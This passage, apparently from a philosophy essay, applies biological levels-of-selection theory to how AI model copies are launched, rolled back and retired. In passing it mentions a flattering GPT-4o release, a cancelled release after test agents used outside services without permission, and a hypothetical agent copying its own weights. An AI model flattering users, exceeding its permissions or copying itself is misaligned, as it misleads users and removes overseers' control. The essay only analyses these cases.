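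The launch of the flattering version of GPT-4o was close to winner-takes-all, since one user's thumbs-up would almost certainly not have changed the comparison. This classification is fairly secure because OpenAI explained which results it relied on, although it didn't decide the launch by applying a formula to the ratings.

It is harder to tell at which level performance led to the rollback four days later. OpenAI was responding to a weekend of feedback, which could have reflected conversations in general or a few striking examples that many people had seen. If a few examples were enough, the rollback resembled the two-strikes rule. The return of GPT-4o after subscribers complained in August 2025 may also have depended on a threshold, but it would have been a number of complaints, and a user can complain about losing a model without having any particular conversation in mind.

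The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release is the most likely example of the two-strikes rule, with test runs as the sessions. When an agent uses outside services without permission, a handful of cases could stop a release even if thousands of other runs go well. However, Engadget describes the kinds of misbehaviour rather than how OpenAI weighed them, and the company may have been comparing failure rates.

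Choosing a starting point for a successor is probably winner-takes-all, since a team normally builds on one base model and drops the others. Developers of commercial models publish little about how they choose. The rule in population-based training is known exactly, because Xu and colleagues wrote it into their software. There, the score on the whole test set determines which models replicate.

If an agent copied its own weights, each successful run would add its own copy, as in the proportional rule. Each copy would have a definite parent, so the two accountants would agree. This case is still hypothetical.

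A retirement on a date fixed in advance follows none of the three rules, because the date would be the same even if every session had gone differently. Retirement is much harder to classify for a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which stayed in service past its earliest retirement date.

### One level, several levels or a choice of description

The routes give different answers, which raises an older question about whether there is always a correct level at which selection acts. Realists think there is, whether or not anyone can discover it. Conventionalists think several descriptions can be equally correct and scientists should pick the most useful one. "Pluralism" has caused confusion because it can refer to either view. Sober and Wilson distinguish the realist claim that selection really does act at several levels from the claim that one process can be described at several levels, which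 makes the level partly a convention.

Bourrat has argued against separate levels of selection. He says that if biologists compare the success of individuals and groups in the same environment over the same period, group selection turns out to be a by-product of selection on individuals. The two levels are then two perspectives on one process. The proportional rule fits this view well, because the 8 copies that A's fleet gained over the month are the same copies credited to its 800 successful sessions at 0.01 each.

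His argument is less persuasive for the winner-takes-all rule. We can still divide A's 15 copies among its sessions so that the totals agree, but the comparison between averages, not this division, explains why A got 15 copies rather than 8. Prieto makes a related point about the honeybee's sting. Biologists can explain the sting by its benefits to the bee's relatives or to the colony, and the two explanations can be mathematically equivalent without describing the same causes.

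The view that several interactors exist at once is easier to defend for AI models than for many animals, because one company can apply several rules to the same weights. In one month, software might add copies of model A because successful chats had brought users back, while a development team dropped A as the basis for a successor because another model did better on 300 test runs. A conversation would be the interactor in the first case, while in the second the results across the whole set of tests would cause the differential replication. These answers don't conflict, because Hull treats something as an interactor based on its role in a particular process.

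Biologists can measure a group's success by how many members it contributes to the next generation or by how many new groups it founds. Okasha argues that we can choose between a group-level and an individual-level description only with the first measure, because an account that mentions only individuals can then cover the same change. Adding served copies to an existing fleet is roughly like adding members, while training a successor that gets its own fleet is more like founding a group. Founding new groups isn't enough to show selection at the higher level, though, since herds of fast deer might split into new herds more often simply because they lose fewer deer.

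He also points out that, as groups of cells evolved into many-celled bodies, there must have been a long period when it was unclear whether selection was acting on the cells or on the groups. Such vagueness doesn't support conventionalism. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but noon is day whatever anyone decides. Similarly, a provider might combine average ratings with the number of grave failures in a way that fits none of the three rules neatly, but there would still be a fact about whether changing a given session would have changed the number of copies.

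Conventionalists are right that when no copy has a parent session, no fact settles whether the two accountants should credit a hundredth of a copy to a successful session or to its whole fleet. They are wrong if they extend this to the copying rule, because whether one more success would have led the provider to load more copies doesn't depend on how anyone assigns credit.

The winner-takes-all rule still leaves a question of wording. Someone who follows Lloyd may call the compared set of sessions an interactor because its average made a difference that no single session made. Someone who also requires functional nonadditivity will say that the sessions were the interactors and that the provider combined their effects, as an election combines votes. The second description is more accurate. A voter in a landslide has still voted, even though the result would have been the same without her,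 and counting the ballots doesn't make the winner's voters a cohesive whole.
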